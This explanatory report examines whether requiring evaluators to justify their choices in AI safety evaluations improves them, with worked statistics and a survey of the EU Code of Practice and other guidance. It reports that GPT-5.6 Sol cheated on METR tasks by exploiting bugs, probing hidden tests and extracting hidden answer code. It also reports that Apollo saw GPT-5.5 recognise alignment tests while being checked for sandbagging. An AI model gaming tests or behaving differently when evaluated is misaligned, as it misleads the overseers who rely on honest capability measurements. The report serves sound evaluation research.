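# Written justification of evaluators' choices in AI safety evaluations, and whether it makes the evaluations better

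## What choices are left to evaluators, and what does it mean to justify them in writing?

An AI safety evaluation is a test or set of tests of whether an AI system can do something dangerous or tends to behave dangerously. Developers run these tests before releasing a new model, and outside companies and government institutes run them too. Evaluators must make many decisions for which no rule exists: which tests to use, how hard to try to draw out dangerous behavior, and what score should cause alarm. Laws, technical standards and developers' own safety policies increasingly call for evaluators to write down their reasons. The hope is that having to give reasons will make evaluators choose more carefully, but they may choose as before and just get better at writing reasons.

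### From a worry to a conclusion

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains evaluation to newcomers in three steps: decide what to measure, decide how to measure it, and work out what the results mean. These steps are harder than they sound because evaluators can't test for the danger directly. They can't have someone build a bioweapon to find out whether a model helps, for example. Instead, they measure a proxy, such as whether the model gives accurate laboratory advice, and then argue from the proxy to the danger.

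*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example. An official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. This is the threat model, a description of who might do what harm and with what help. The official then narrows it to insiders, meaning developers who already work at the plant. Insiders know the plant, so the evaluation doesn't need to test skill at scouting a target from outside, but it still tests skill at getting from one machine to others on the same network ("lateral movement"). The next choice is a threshold, the level at which the capability counts as dangerous. In this example, the threshold is code that moves through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. Experts then analyse the results and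 decide about deployment.

In-house teams at the developer do much of this work, and contractors do some. Gekker and colleagues, for example, wrote their paper at Pattern Labs, a contractor that builds tests for governments and AI developers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests of its models by the independent organisations METR and Apollo Research and by the British government's AI Security Institute. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators the combined advice of ten governments and public bodies, including the United States, the European Union and Kenya.

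### The choices, in the order they come up

Evaluators have plenty of advice but little settled practice. Consistent methods "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST. That leaves evaluators with discretionary choices, meaning decisions that no rule settles and on which competent evaluators could differ. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar, long-standing notion from law and applies it to the people who judge which of two AI answers is better. Like a judge, they have discretion wherever the principles conflict or fail to decide the case. Discretion in this sense is not a fault, because somebody has to decide those cases.

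Evaluators first choose a threat model. This choice is partly a value judgment because it determines whose harm counts and which attackers matter. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes a checklist under which test designers should acknowledge contested normative choices of this kind.

The evaluator then picks the tests. Gekker and colleagues point out that evaluators have repeatedly used puzzles from a public hacking competition to measure cyber capability, although some of those puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze, test general computer science. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that deciding to automate grading can lead evaluators to choose tests that a machine can easily score.

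Evaluators must choose which version of the model to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that snapshots from before release are often less capable than the model released to the public. Evaluators must also choose whether to leave the safeguards on. Taking them off simulates an attacker who has found a way around them.

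Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and much of it goes into the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and limits. The right harness depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. OpenAI recommends a fixed setup for comparing models, but the strongest credible setup for finding out what one model can do. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. Outside evaluators' choice of harness is also limited, because OpenAI asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own agent software.

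Scoring requires judgment, especially when a model does something unexpected. Pass-or-fail scoring gives no credit to a model that gets 90% of the way through a procedure and fails at the last step. That may be appropriate if the concern is AI acting alone, but inappropriate if the concern is AI helping a person who can finish the job. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count a success achieved by cheating. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks of about 13 hours if exploits counted as successes, and about 6 hours if they didn't.

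Evaluators choose the threshold that determines what a score is taken to show. McCaslin and colleagues give an example entry in which an evaluator commits in advance to treating any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting, which would be a rule-out result. The 60% comes from a human baseline, the score of science undergraduates on the same test, so the conclusion also depends on which people the evaluator recruits. If the evaluator had recruited postdocs, the threshold would presumably be higher and more models would fall below it. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found shortcomings in how researchers had set them up.

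Even with all of this fixed, evaluators still have to interpret the result, and two careful people could do so quite differently. For example, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might get its release blocked. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples the evaluators found moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test.

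Finally, the evaluator chooses what to report, and this choice can hide all the others. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) discusses behavioural experiments on AI agents, where another run takes seconds and costs pennies. A researcher can try dozens of prompts and publish one, leaving no visible trace of the rest. The same is true of any safety test that is quick and cheap to rerun.

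### Describing, justifying, disclosing, recording

Suppose the evaluators in the infrastructure case drop one of their tests. "We ran eleven of the twelve tasks" describes the choice. A justification gives a reason for it that a competent colleague could check or dispute. "The suite does not cover movement between machines" discloses a limitation, which is useful but doesn't establish whether the evaluators should have allowed the gap. Recording the choice at the time means writing down the decision and the reason when the decision is made, so that nobody can fit the reason to the result afterwards.

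People often mistake a description of a method for a justification of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for justification because the developer named its elicitation methods (prompt engineering, fine-tuning and the use of tools) but gave no evidence that they match the effort a real attacker would make. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Audit Cards*, where they define justifications as "explicit arguments to support methodological choices" and list limitations separately.

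Dated records get less attention than the rest. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave pilot runs and mid-run fixes out of the reporting format in *Evaluation Cards* and refer them to other mechanisms, because, they argue, evaluators will not fill in fields for things that never get published. The International Network comes closer to such a record in its guidance, which tells evaluators who adjust prompts or scoring rules between runs to log what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. A decision record is a dated entry that gives the choice, the reason for it, the alternatives considered, and what would reverse it. The log would become one if evaluators added the last two.

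Here is an invented example. First the entry as a busy team might write it:

> Network task removed from suite. Too noisy.

This does give a reason. But a reader cannot tell how noisy the task was, whether anyone could have cured the noise, or whether the team had already seen the new model's score when it lost patience with the test. Now the same choice as a decision record:

> 14 May: We are taking the network task out of the scored suite before the first run of the new model. In 20 trial runs with the previous model, the simulated network crashed 8 times, and the scorer counted each crash as a failure by the model. The model passed once, which is 5% of all runs, or about 8% of the 12 that finished. The threshold is 10%, and 12 runs are too few to tell which side of it the model falls on. More runs would give a more exact score, but the crashes would still push it down. Ignoring the crashed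 runs would lose the ones we most need, since crashes come mainly in long sessions, where the model has got furthest. Repairing the network is the best answer, but it takes three weeks and the release decision is due in two. No other task covers movement between machines, so we cannot claim a rule-out result for that skill, and we will say so in the report. We would reverse this decision if the repair finishes early or the release date moves. An engineer from another team has read this entry.

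The long entry, unlike the short one, shows that the fault in the task biased the score as well as adding noise. Crashes can only lower the score, so the fault made the model look safer than it was. Anyone who reads the entry may well ask why the release cannot wait a week.

The entry could still be fake. Someone who had watched the new model pass the network task four times could write the same text and backdate it to get rid of an awkward result. That would be a rationalisation, a reason invented to defend a choice already made on other grounds.

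### A good evaluation and a good report

Evaluation quality has several parts. An evaluation is valid if it measures what it claims to measure and its result holds outside the laboratory. The network task, for example, was partly measuring crashes. An evaluation is reliable if a second run would give the same answer. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) treats validity and reliability as conditions for calling the field a science, and RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) has much the same aims. Quality also depends on care, which means that someone read the transcripts, checked the grader and seriously tried to get the model to succeed. Finally, the conclusion has to follow from the results. A low score after a half-hearted attempt does not show that a model is incapable.

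Reporting quality is how fully and clearly a document describes and explains an evaluation, whatever the evaluation's merit. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a highly flawed evaluation can meet their standard, provided that the report lets an outsider see the flaws. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks for review to a team that had no review, if the team admitted and justified this. A good evaluation can also be poorly reported, for instance if a team repaired the crashing network, reran everything and never mentioned it.

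### What the reasons might do

One claim about written justification is that it improves the choice itself. An evaluator who has to list alternatives and state what would reverse the decision must think of some alternatives and know what the decision depends on. Weak reasons are easier to notice on paper, and evaluators may be less comfortable leaving them there if they expect a critical reader. Written commitments also make disagreements come up earlier. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), advises clients to have their disagreements while they design a test, because disagreements over what the results mean do more damage.

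A competing view is that written justification mainly improves the documentation rather than the evaluation. Evaluators often follow earlier practice, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists among the key influences on their choices. If they made a choice out of habit or to meet a deadline, asking for reasons may only produce a respectable explanation afterwards. Writing it takes time that could have gone into testing. Reuel and colleagues observe that forms and checklists burden the people who fill them in, repeat work across teams, and have historically had few users. Worse, good documentation can reassure people who should be worried. Buyl and colleagues fear a similar problem in their own field, a false sense of ethical compliance.

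Both claims are plausible, and each could be true in different cases. Written reasons can also be useful when they don't change what the evaluator does. A reader who learns why the network task is missing can discount the conclusion accordingly, even though the evaluation itself is no better or worse. Most reporting standards are meant to provide this benefit, but showing that readers are better informed doesn't show that the evaluations have improved.

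Which of these effects to expect probably depends on the conditions under which people write, including when they write. An evaluator who writes before seeing the results cannot tailor the reason to them. Preregistration applies this principle by fixing and dating a study's plan before its results are in. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "the most important protection against post-hoc rationalisation" but finds it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

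Who reads the reasons also matters. A colleague on the same deadline, a specialist from a government institute and a member of the public will notice different problems. The public may also get a censored version, since McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold hazardous details if an independent body sees them and vouches for them. Bad reasons must also have consequences. The engineer who read the invented entry might have told the team to repair the network first, but if the team could still release on schedule without doing so, the record would be complete even though the test was still missing.

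## How far can these choices move a safety result?

Asking evaluators for reasons is only worthwhile if their choices change the results. In June 2026, one choice changed a result more than twentyfold. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got a score of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated.

### Three scores for one model

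The score is a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model has an even chance of success. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A horizon of 11 hours therefore describes how much human labour the model can replace, not how long it can work alone, as METR (2026) explained in a January note on common misreadings of the measure.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness.

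METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, because the model didn't do the task, and gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. But a model that cheats may also have been able to do the task honestly, in which case the rule understates its ability. Discarding the cheating runs avoids guessing whether it could have, and gives 71 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. This last rule is harder to defend, because finding an answer key is little evidence that a model can do tasks that have none, but someone worried about models getting their way by any means might still want to see the result.

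According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The figures of 11.3 and 71 hours depend on catching the cheating, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The highest figure is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable measurements. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, so the 95% confidence interval around 71 hours runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

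METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon did little to support it, and deciding which other evidence to trust was another discretionary choice.

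### From test runs to a number

Even when no model cheats, METR has to turn passes and failures into a horizon. It has about 230 tasks, and a model typically attempts each one eight times. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software finds the h and β that best fit the results.

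Until March 2026, the software also mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only among the longest tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The post also tries alternatives that are matters of judgment. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable fitting methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the public tasks, which a model might have seen in training, cut its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, although Anthropic said that it had not trained on them. The post also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the performance was strictly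 better, because a few failures on easy tasks had been keeping the fitted curve shallow.

Most of these variants stay inside METR's confidence intervals, but only because the intervals are very wide. The post's author thinks that the selection of tasks matters more than the analysis. There are few long tasks to select from. In the January version of the suite (METR, 2026), 31 of 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

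A statistical model can also change a conclusion while barely changing the score. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST as AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well an AI model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. They analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks. On the benchmark that NIST's *New Report* plots, the estimates look much the same whichever method produced them, but the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for luck in which questions went into the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

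Suppose a model scores 40% and the threshold for concern is 45%. The interval for those exact questions might run from 37% to 43%, which puts the model clearly below the threshold. The interval for questions of that kind in general might run from 30% to 50%, in which case the model could be above the threshold. The second interval is usually the relevant one for safety, since attackers don't restrict themselves to the benchmark. Keller and colleagues favour a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates how hard each question is. It can narrow the interval but requires more assumptions.

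### Software, budget and attempts

The harness and budget can change what a model manages to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack, when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long session. OpenAI also cites a test in which the AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving when the budget ran out.

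An evaluator could defend either budget. The larger one is closer to what a well-funded attacker would spend. The smaller one is cheaper and may match a typical attacker's spending, but it also makes the model look safer.

The number of attempts matters in the same way. An attack that works 5% of the time will work at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators fix the number of attempts beforehand and report the whole sequence, so that they can't stop when the result suits them.

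A safety result can also depend on whether the evaluator uses a model's website or its API, the interface for programmers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.3 Instant's answers to the same safety questions through the ChatGPT website and through the API. On 203 questions from SafetyBench, the model scored 88.5% through the API and 85.9% through the website. With web search on, its scores fell to 80.6% through the API and 84.4% through the website. These gaps are small, but the order reversed, and most evaluators test only the API.

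### The wording of the test

Evaluators often use a second model as a judge to decide whether a response is harmful. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected responses from six models to 400 harmful requests and had the same judge rate them under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure moved this share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

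Other results moved much less. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points. The biggest swings were in copyright, where people could reasonably disagree about what is harmful. The wording changed the rate for chemical and biological requests by 4.3 points, which is still large relative to their average rate of 5.5%. Zhang can't tell which version was right because there were no human ratings to compare with.

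Question format can have a similar effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared multiple-choice questions with the same questions in open-ended form. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, models gave a non-sycophantic answer 33.7% of the time with options and 53.3% without. GPT-5.2 came first in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the scoring as well as the question format and doesn't mean the models became less sycophantic.

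### Running every defensible version

One response to this is to run a multiverse analysis instead of choosing a single option at each decision. The researcher lists the defensible options for each decision, runs the analysis under every combination and reports the spread of results. The number of combinations grows quickly. For example, four decisions with three options each make 81.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* tests whether extra software around a model changes its safety scores, and repeats the analysis in many different versions. One kind of software splits a task into parts, sends them to separate calls to the model and combines the answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, and the effect was statistically significant in all 18 versions of the primary analysis. Another kind adds a critic that reviews the model's answer. It lowered safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis,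 but significantly improved it in 74.2% of 384 exploratory versions, which covered five of the six models. A researcher who ran only one version could have reported either result for the critic and given a respectable reason for the method.

A stable result can still mislead, because a multiverse tests only the choices it varies. The software that splits up tasks usually dropped the answer options, so the model calls that handled the subtasks received open-ended questions. At least part of the 7.3-point drop may therefore come from the test format, even though the drop appeared in all 18 versions.

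The 74.2% also depends on which versions somebody chose to include, so it shouldn't be read as a vote. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that including many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. No set of versions is the correct one, but evidence can settle some choices. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared options for eight aspects of a test setup by checking, among other things, whether scores rose steadily as a model trained. Using several prompts helped consistently, while the best way to pose the task depended on the model's size.

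### Picking the lowest of five

Variation distorts a safety result most when evaluators see several results and then pick one. Suppose a model would get 50% of all questions of a certain kind right, and the evaluator tests it on 100 of them. The standard error, the typical distance between a test score and the true score, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the evaluator treats any score under 45% as a rule-out, the threshold is one standard error below the true score, so a single test gives a false rule-out about 16% of the time.

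Now the evaluator runs five independent variants of the test and reports the lowest score. The chance that all five stay above 45% is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so the chance of a false rule-out is about 58%. The lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard errors below the truth, which is 5.8 points. The expected score is therefore 44.2%, already under the threshold. (These figures assume that scores follow a normal curve. Counting whole questions exactly gives 14% and 52% in place of 16% and 58%.)

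Real variants are rarely independent, because they usually share questions. If the 100 questions happen to be unusually hard for this model, all five scores will be low together. Picking the lowest only exploits the luck that the variants don't share. If every pair of variants has the same correlation ρ, the expected drop is 5.8 × √(1 − ρ) points:

| Correlation between variants | Expected drop in the reported score | Chance of a false rule-out |
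|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5.8 points | 58% |
| 0.75 | 2.9 points | 33% |
| 1 (identical scores) | 0 | 16% |

In another respect the example is too optimistic, because it assumes all five variants have the same true score. The true scores under Zhang's 12 sets of instructions clearly differed, since some sets made the judge stricter on almost every model. Testing on 400 questions would halve the standard error and the gain from picking a lucky result, but not the gain from picking a lenient judge.

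An evaluator could give a good reason for each of the five variants. The first uses last year's harness, which keeps the results comparable. The second is multiple-choice, so no judge can get the scoring wrong, and the third is open-ended, because that is how people use the model. The fourth has a small budget because most attackers have little money. The fifth leaves out public questions that the model may have seen. If the evaluator reports the fourth because it gives the lowest score, the argument about attackers' money is no weaker, but the chance of a false rule-out is still 58% if the variants are independent. A reader would need to know that the other four existed, or that the evaluator had committed to the fourth before seeing any scores, which preregistration would show.

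Producing the variants is also getting easier. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI systems analyse the same data independently, and another AI system checked whether each analysis used a sound method. The results varied much as human analysts' results do. They warn that selective reporting becomes easier when defensible analyses take little effort to produce.

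This can happen even when the evaluator is honest. A team that expected a rule-out but gets 52% may look for a fault in the harness, find one, fix it and run the test again. If the score had been 43%, the same team might not have looked. Each fix is a real improvement made for a true reason, but the team stops looking for faults when it likes the score.

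## What do rules and reporting standards ask evaluators to justify?

Most existing rules require developers to justify the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release, but only to describe the tests that led to it. For example, developers who follow the European Union's Code of Practice must report every result that bears on a serious risk, so an evaluator who ran five variants of a test and reported only the lowest score would probably break the Code. An evaluator who ran only the most lenient variant would not break it. The developer would have to describe that test in its report, but not explain why it was chosen.

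### What developers owe the European Union

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to meet those duties. CSET called its safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter covers systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It singles out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

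Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove in some other way that they do. The duties took effect in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026.

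A developer that signs writes a Framework, which is its general safety policy. It also writes a Model Report for each model covered, normally due by the time the model goes on the market. It sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

Developers have to justify their thresholds, which the Code calls risk tiers, in the Framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A developer could describe a tier as starting at 45% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. To justify that tier, the developer would have to explain why a model that scores 44% is acceptable to release. It might cite a trial in which novices with help from such a model still failed at the laboratory work.

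Developers must also justify their trigger points, the moments during a model's life when they run quick extra tests. For example, a developer that tests each time it quadruples the computing power used for training would have to explain why no dangerous ability is likely to appear between tests. In the Framework, the developer must also forecast when a model will reach a higher tier and state the assumptions behind the forecast.

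The Model Report must contain "a detailed justification" of why the model's risks are acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and the developer must update the report if one of them occurs. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't carry out a cyberattack alone because it loses track of long tasks. The developer would then list better memory tools as a condition, and would have to update the report if someone released them.

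This resembles the last part of a decision record, the statement of what would reverse the choice. But it applies to the decision to release the model, not to the choices within the evaluation. The team that dropped the network task would have to state what could undermine its conclusion about the model, but not what would make it restore the task.

The justification must also give details of the safety margin, which is the room a developer leaves for error. When setting the margin, developers have to consider that their evaluators may not have elicited everything the model can do. If a model scores 40%, the threshold is 45%, and attackers with better tools could plausibly add 10 points, the 5-point margin is too small. Developers therefore have to take a position on how good their elicitation was, although the Code doesn't require them to put a number on it.

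The Code does not define a good justification, although its glossary defines many other terms, including "best practice", "state of the art" and "internal validity".

### The tests themselves

Measure 7.3 requires developers to describe how they ran their tests, what tasks they used, how they scored the answers, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with any human baselines. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Readers can use the samples to check what the grader accepted as a success. Developers must justify their account of the risks, including how likely and how severe the harm would be, but they can meet every requirement about the tests without explaining why they chose one test over another.

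Appendix 3, which sets the detailed rules for evaluations, does not require the selection of tests to be justified either. Instead, it limits evaluators' discretion. Evaluations must be valid and reproducible. Elicitation must be at least state of the art and at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve. Evaluators must be qualified and have enough time, with 20 business days as the benchmark in most cases.

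These limits may improve evaluations more than a written reason would. An evaluator who must match the attackers' tools can't pick a weak harness and then write a persuasive defense of it. But someone still has to judge whether the harness matches, and the Model Report only has to describe the harness.

Measure 10.1 of the Code comes closest to requiring developers to justify their tests. Developers must keep track of their key decisions, and of why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer alternative if they rely on it to show that they followed the Code. This would cover the choice of an elicitation method, for instance. The AI Office sees the reasons only if it asks for them. Developers don't have to keep the reasons in one place and may compile them after the request arrives.

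"Keep track" implies that the reasons should already exist by then, but developers don't have to date them. The AI Office might find it hard to tell a careful developer's file of dated entries from reasons that a careless developer pieced together from old messages two years later.

The deadlines are also odd, because the justification can be due before most of the evidence. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. It must still hand over an interim report without delay, which must include the justification for release but need not describe the tests. For up to three weeks, the AI Office could therefore check whether the developer's safety argument is consistent, but it would lack most of the evidence needed to check whether the argument is true.

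### Reasons for exceptions

Most of the Code's other requirements to give reasons apply to exceptions. Developers must normally have independent outside evaluators test a model. They may go without if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. A public call open for 20 business days would count as such a search. A developer that relies on either exception has to justify it, and the AI Office can check the justification by asking to see the call and the applications.

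A developer that uses an outside evaluator must explain its choice by reference to the evaluator's expertise, information security and agreement to protect commercial secrets. Two firms could meet all these criteria but differ greatly in how hard they test a model. The developer could hire the less demanding one and still give a true and complete explanation. But the Code also requires the evaluator to be financially independent of the developer and free to reach its own conclusions.

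Developers also have to justify classifying a new model as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an older one. This classification excuses them from outside evaluation and from publishing a summary of the Model Report. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences from the old model that could materially raise the risk.

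If developers have to give reasons only when they depart from a default, the AI Office has less to read and knows that each justification it receives is about something unusual. But this works only where there is a default. There is no standard test for whether a model can help someone attack a power station, so an evaluator who picks a poor test doesn't have to justify it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, is similar but requires less. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators. Before they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also publicly justify any material change to the framework and any redaction in a published document. So a developer has to give a reason for moving a threshold from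 45% to 55%, but not for setting it at 55% in the first place. New York's legislators later revised their own law, the RAISE Act, to bring it close to California's.

A rule about changes is still worth having, because developers are most tempted to move a threshold when a model is about to cross it. A reason published then will get more attention than one in a policy that nobody has yet had to apply.

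### Guidance on choosing and running tests

Official guidance for evaluators covers the tests in more detail, but none of it is binding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to justify a benchmark's relevance to real uses of AI. It also advises them to give a rationale for their tasks and metrics, and to connect it to a definition of what they want to measure. Finally, it asks them to justify their choice to leave the model's safeguards on or off and their settings for sampling parameters such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

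The most useful advice for the problem of the five variants is that evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. They should also tune the settings on different questions from those used for the reported score. As a starting point, the Network suggests setting aside two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test.

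The Network asks evaluators to document the reason for how they split a benchmark's questions. With 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with 4, tune the harness on 150 and keep 46 for the final score. If the model gets about half of those 46 right, the standard error is 7.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points on all 200. Testing on questions that nobody has tuned the harness to keeps tuning from inflating the score, but using only 46 makes the score less precise. A competent colleague might prefer to tune on fewer questions and test on more, so a written reason would help readers understand why the evaluator chose this split.

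The Network also describes preregistration as best practice. In its version, evaluators write, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model for testing. Drafting the report before there are results makes the team decide in advance what it would conclude from a high or low score.

This advice covers only automated tests that third parties can run at scale. It excludes tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards and studies of whether AI helps people do harm, although many of the practices would also apply to tests of agents. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it would not help an evaluator in METR's position, with three very different time horizons for one model, decide which to believe.

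*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says evaluators of every kind should explain why they chose their metrics and methods and why these suit the evaluation's purpose. It says they should also report uncertainty and disclose any relationship with the developer. Knowing about that relationship lets a reader guess at motives that a written justification would leave out.

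In the United States, NIST published its guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The International Network's July document still links to the draft. According to Smith's summary of the draft in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026), evaluators should document what they want to measure, how they will use the results, and whether each benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy. Stating that a benchmark is a proxy discloses a limitation but doesn't explain why the proxy is good enough.

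Another approach is to take some choices away from evaluators. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers object that the draft treats the number of attempts at each task mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they used five per task in their own study of 14 models. A model that succeeds 70% of the time may fail at the same tasks every time, in which case users can avoid giving it those tasks. Or it may fail at different tasks each time, which is much harder to plan for. Running each task once can't distinguish between these, even if the evaluator has an excellent reason for doing so, such as a small budget.

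### Proposals with more demanding reasons

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions that an evaluation depends on. One assumption is that the threat models cover all the serious dangers. Another is that a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real tasks. A third is that the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities well enough that nobody else will get much more out of it.

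In the infrastructure example, the team would have to argue that insiders are the main threat, that success on a simulated network predicts success on a real one, and that its harness is about as good as anything an insider could build. The first claim is especially hard to justify because it partly concerns attacks that nobody on the team has thought of. The missing network task would also make the second harder to justify.

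Barnett and Thiergart would require a developer to halt development if the evaluations show unacceptable danger or if it can't adequately justify their assumptions. They also think that many of these assumptions can't be well justified at present. If they are right, a regulator that applied their rule strictly would have to stop much of AI development. A regulator unwilling to do that would be under pressure to accept poor justifications, and the rule would then produce documents rather than better evaluations. Still, their proposal attaches the clearest consequence to a poor justification, and without some consequence a developer has little incentive to improve either the justification or the test.

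McCaslin and colleagues ask for less justification in STREAM, their reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, but they do cover how evaluators interpret results. Evaluators should state which results would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and what would have falsified their conclusion. They should also report notable disagreements about what the results mean. Justifications normally present only the winning argument, so including the disagreements lets readers judge how close the decision was.

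In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues ask auditors to report and justify the circumstances of an evaluation: who the auditors are, what they set out to examine, their methods, the access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. This could reveal facts that the reason for choosing a particular test would not, such as that the developer allowed only four days for testing. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), by contrast, is a descriptive questionnaire that would help a reader compare two benchmarks but gives little insight into why an evaluator preferred one.

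The table groups the main demands by the choice they cover. "Justify" means the evaluator or developer must give a reason, "describe" means they only have to say what they did, and a dash means there is no specific demand.

| Choice | European Commission's Code | International Network | ISED | Barnett and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats considered | Justify | Describe | Describe | Justify |
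| Tests | Describe | Justify | Justify | Justify |
| Safeguards on or off | Describe results for both | Justify | Describe | – |
| Elicitation and settings | Describe; justify on request | Justify | Describe | Justify |
| Scoring | Describe | Justify | Justify | – |
| Settings tried and dropped | Key decisions on request | Justify the final choice | – | – |
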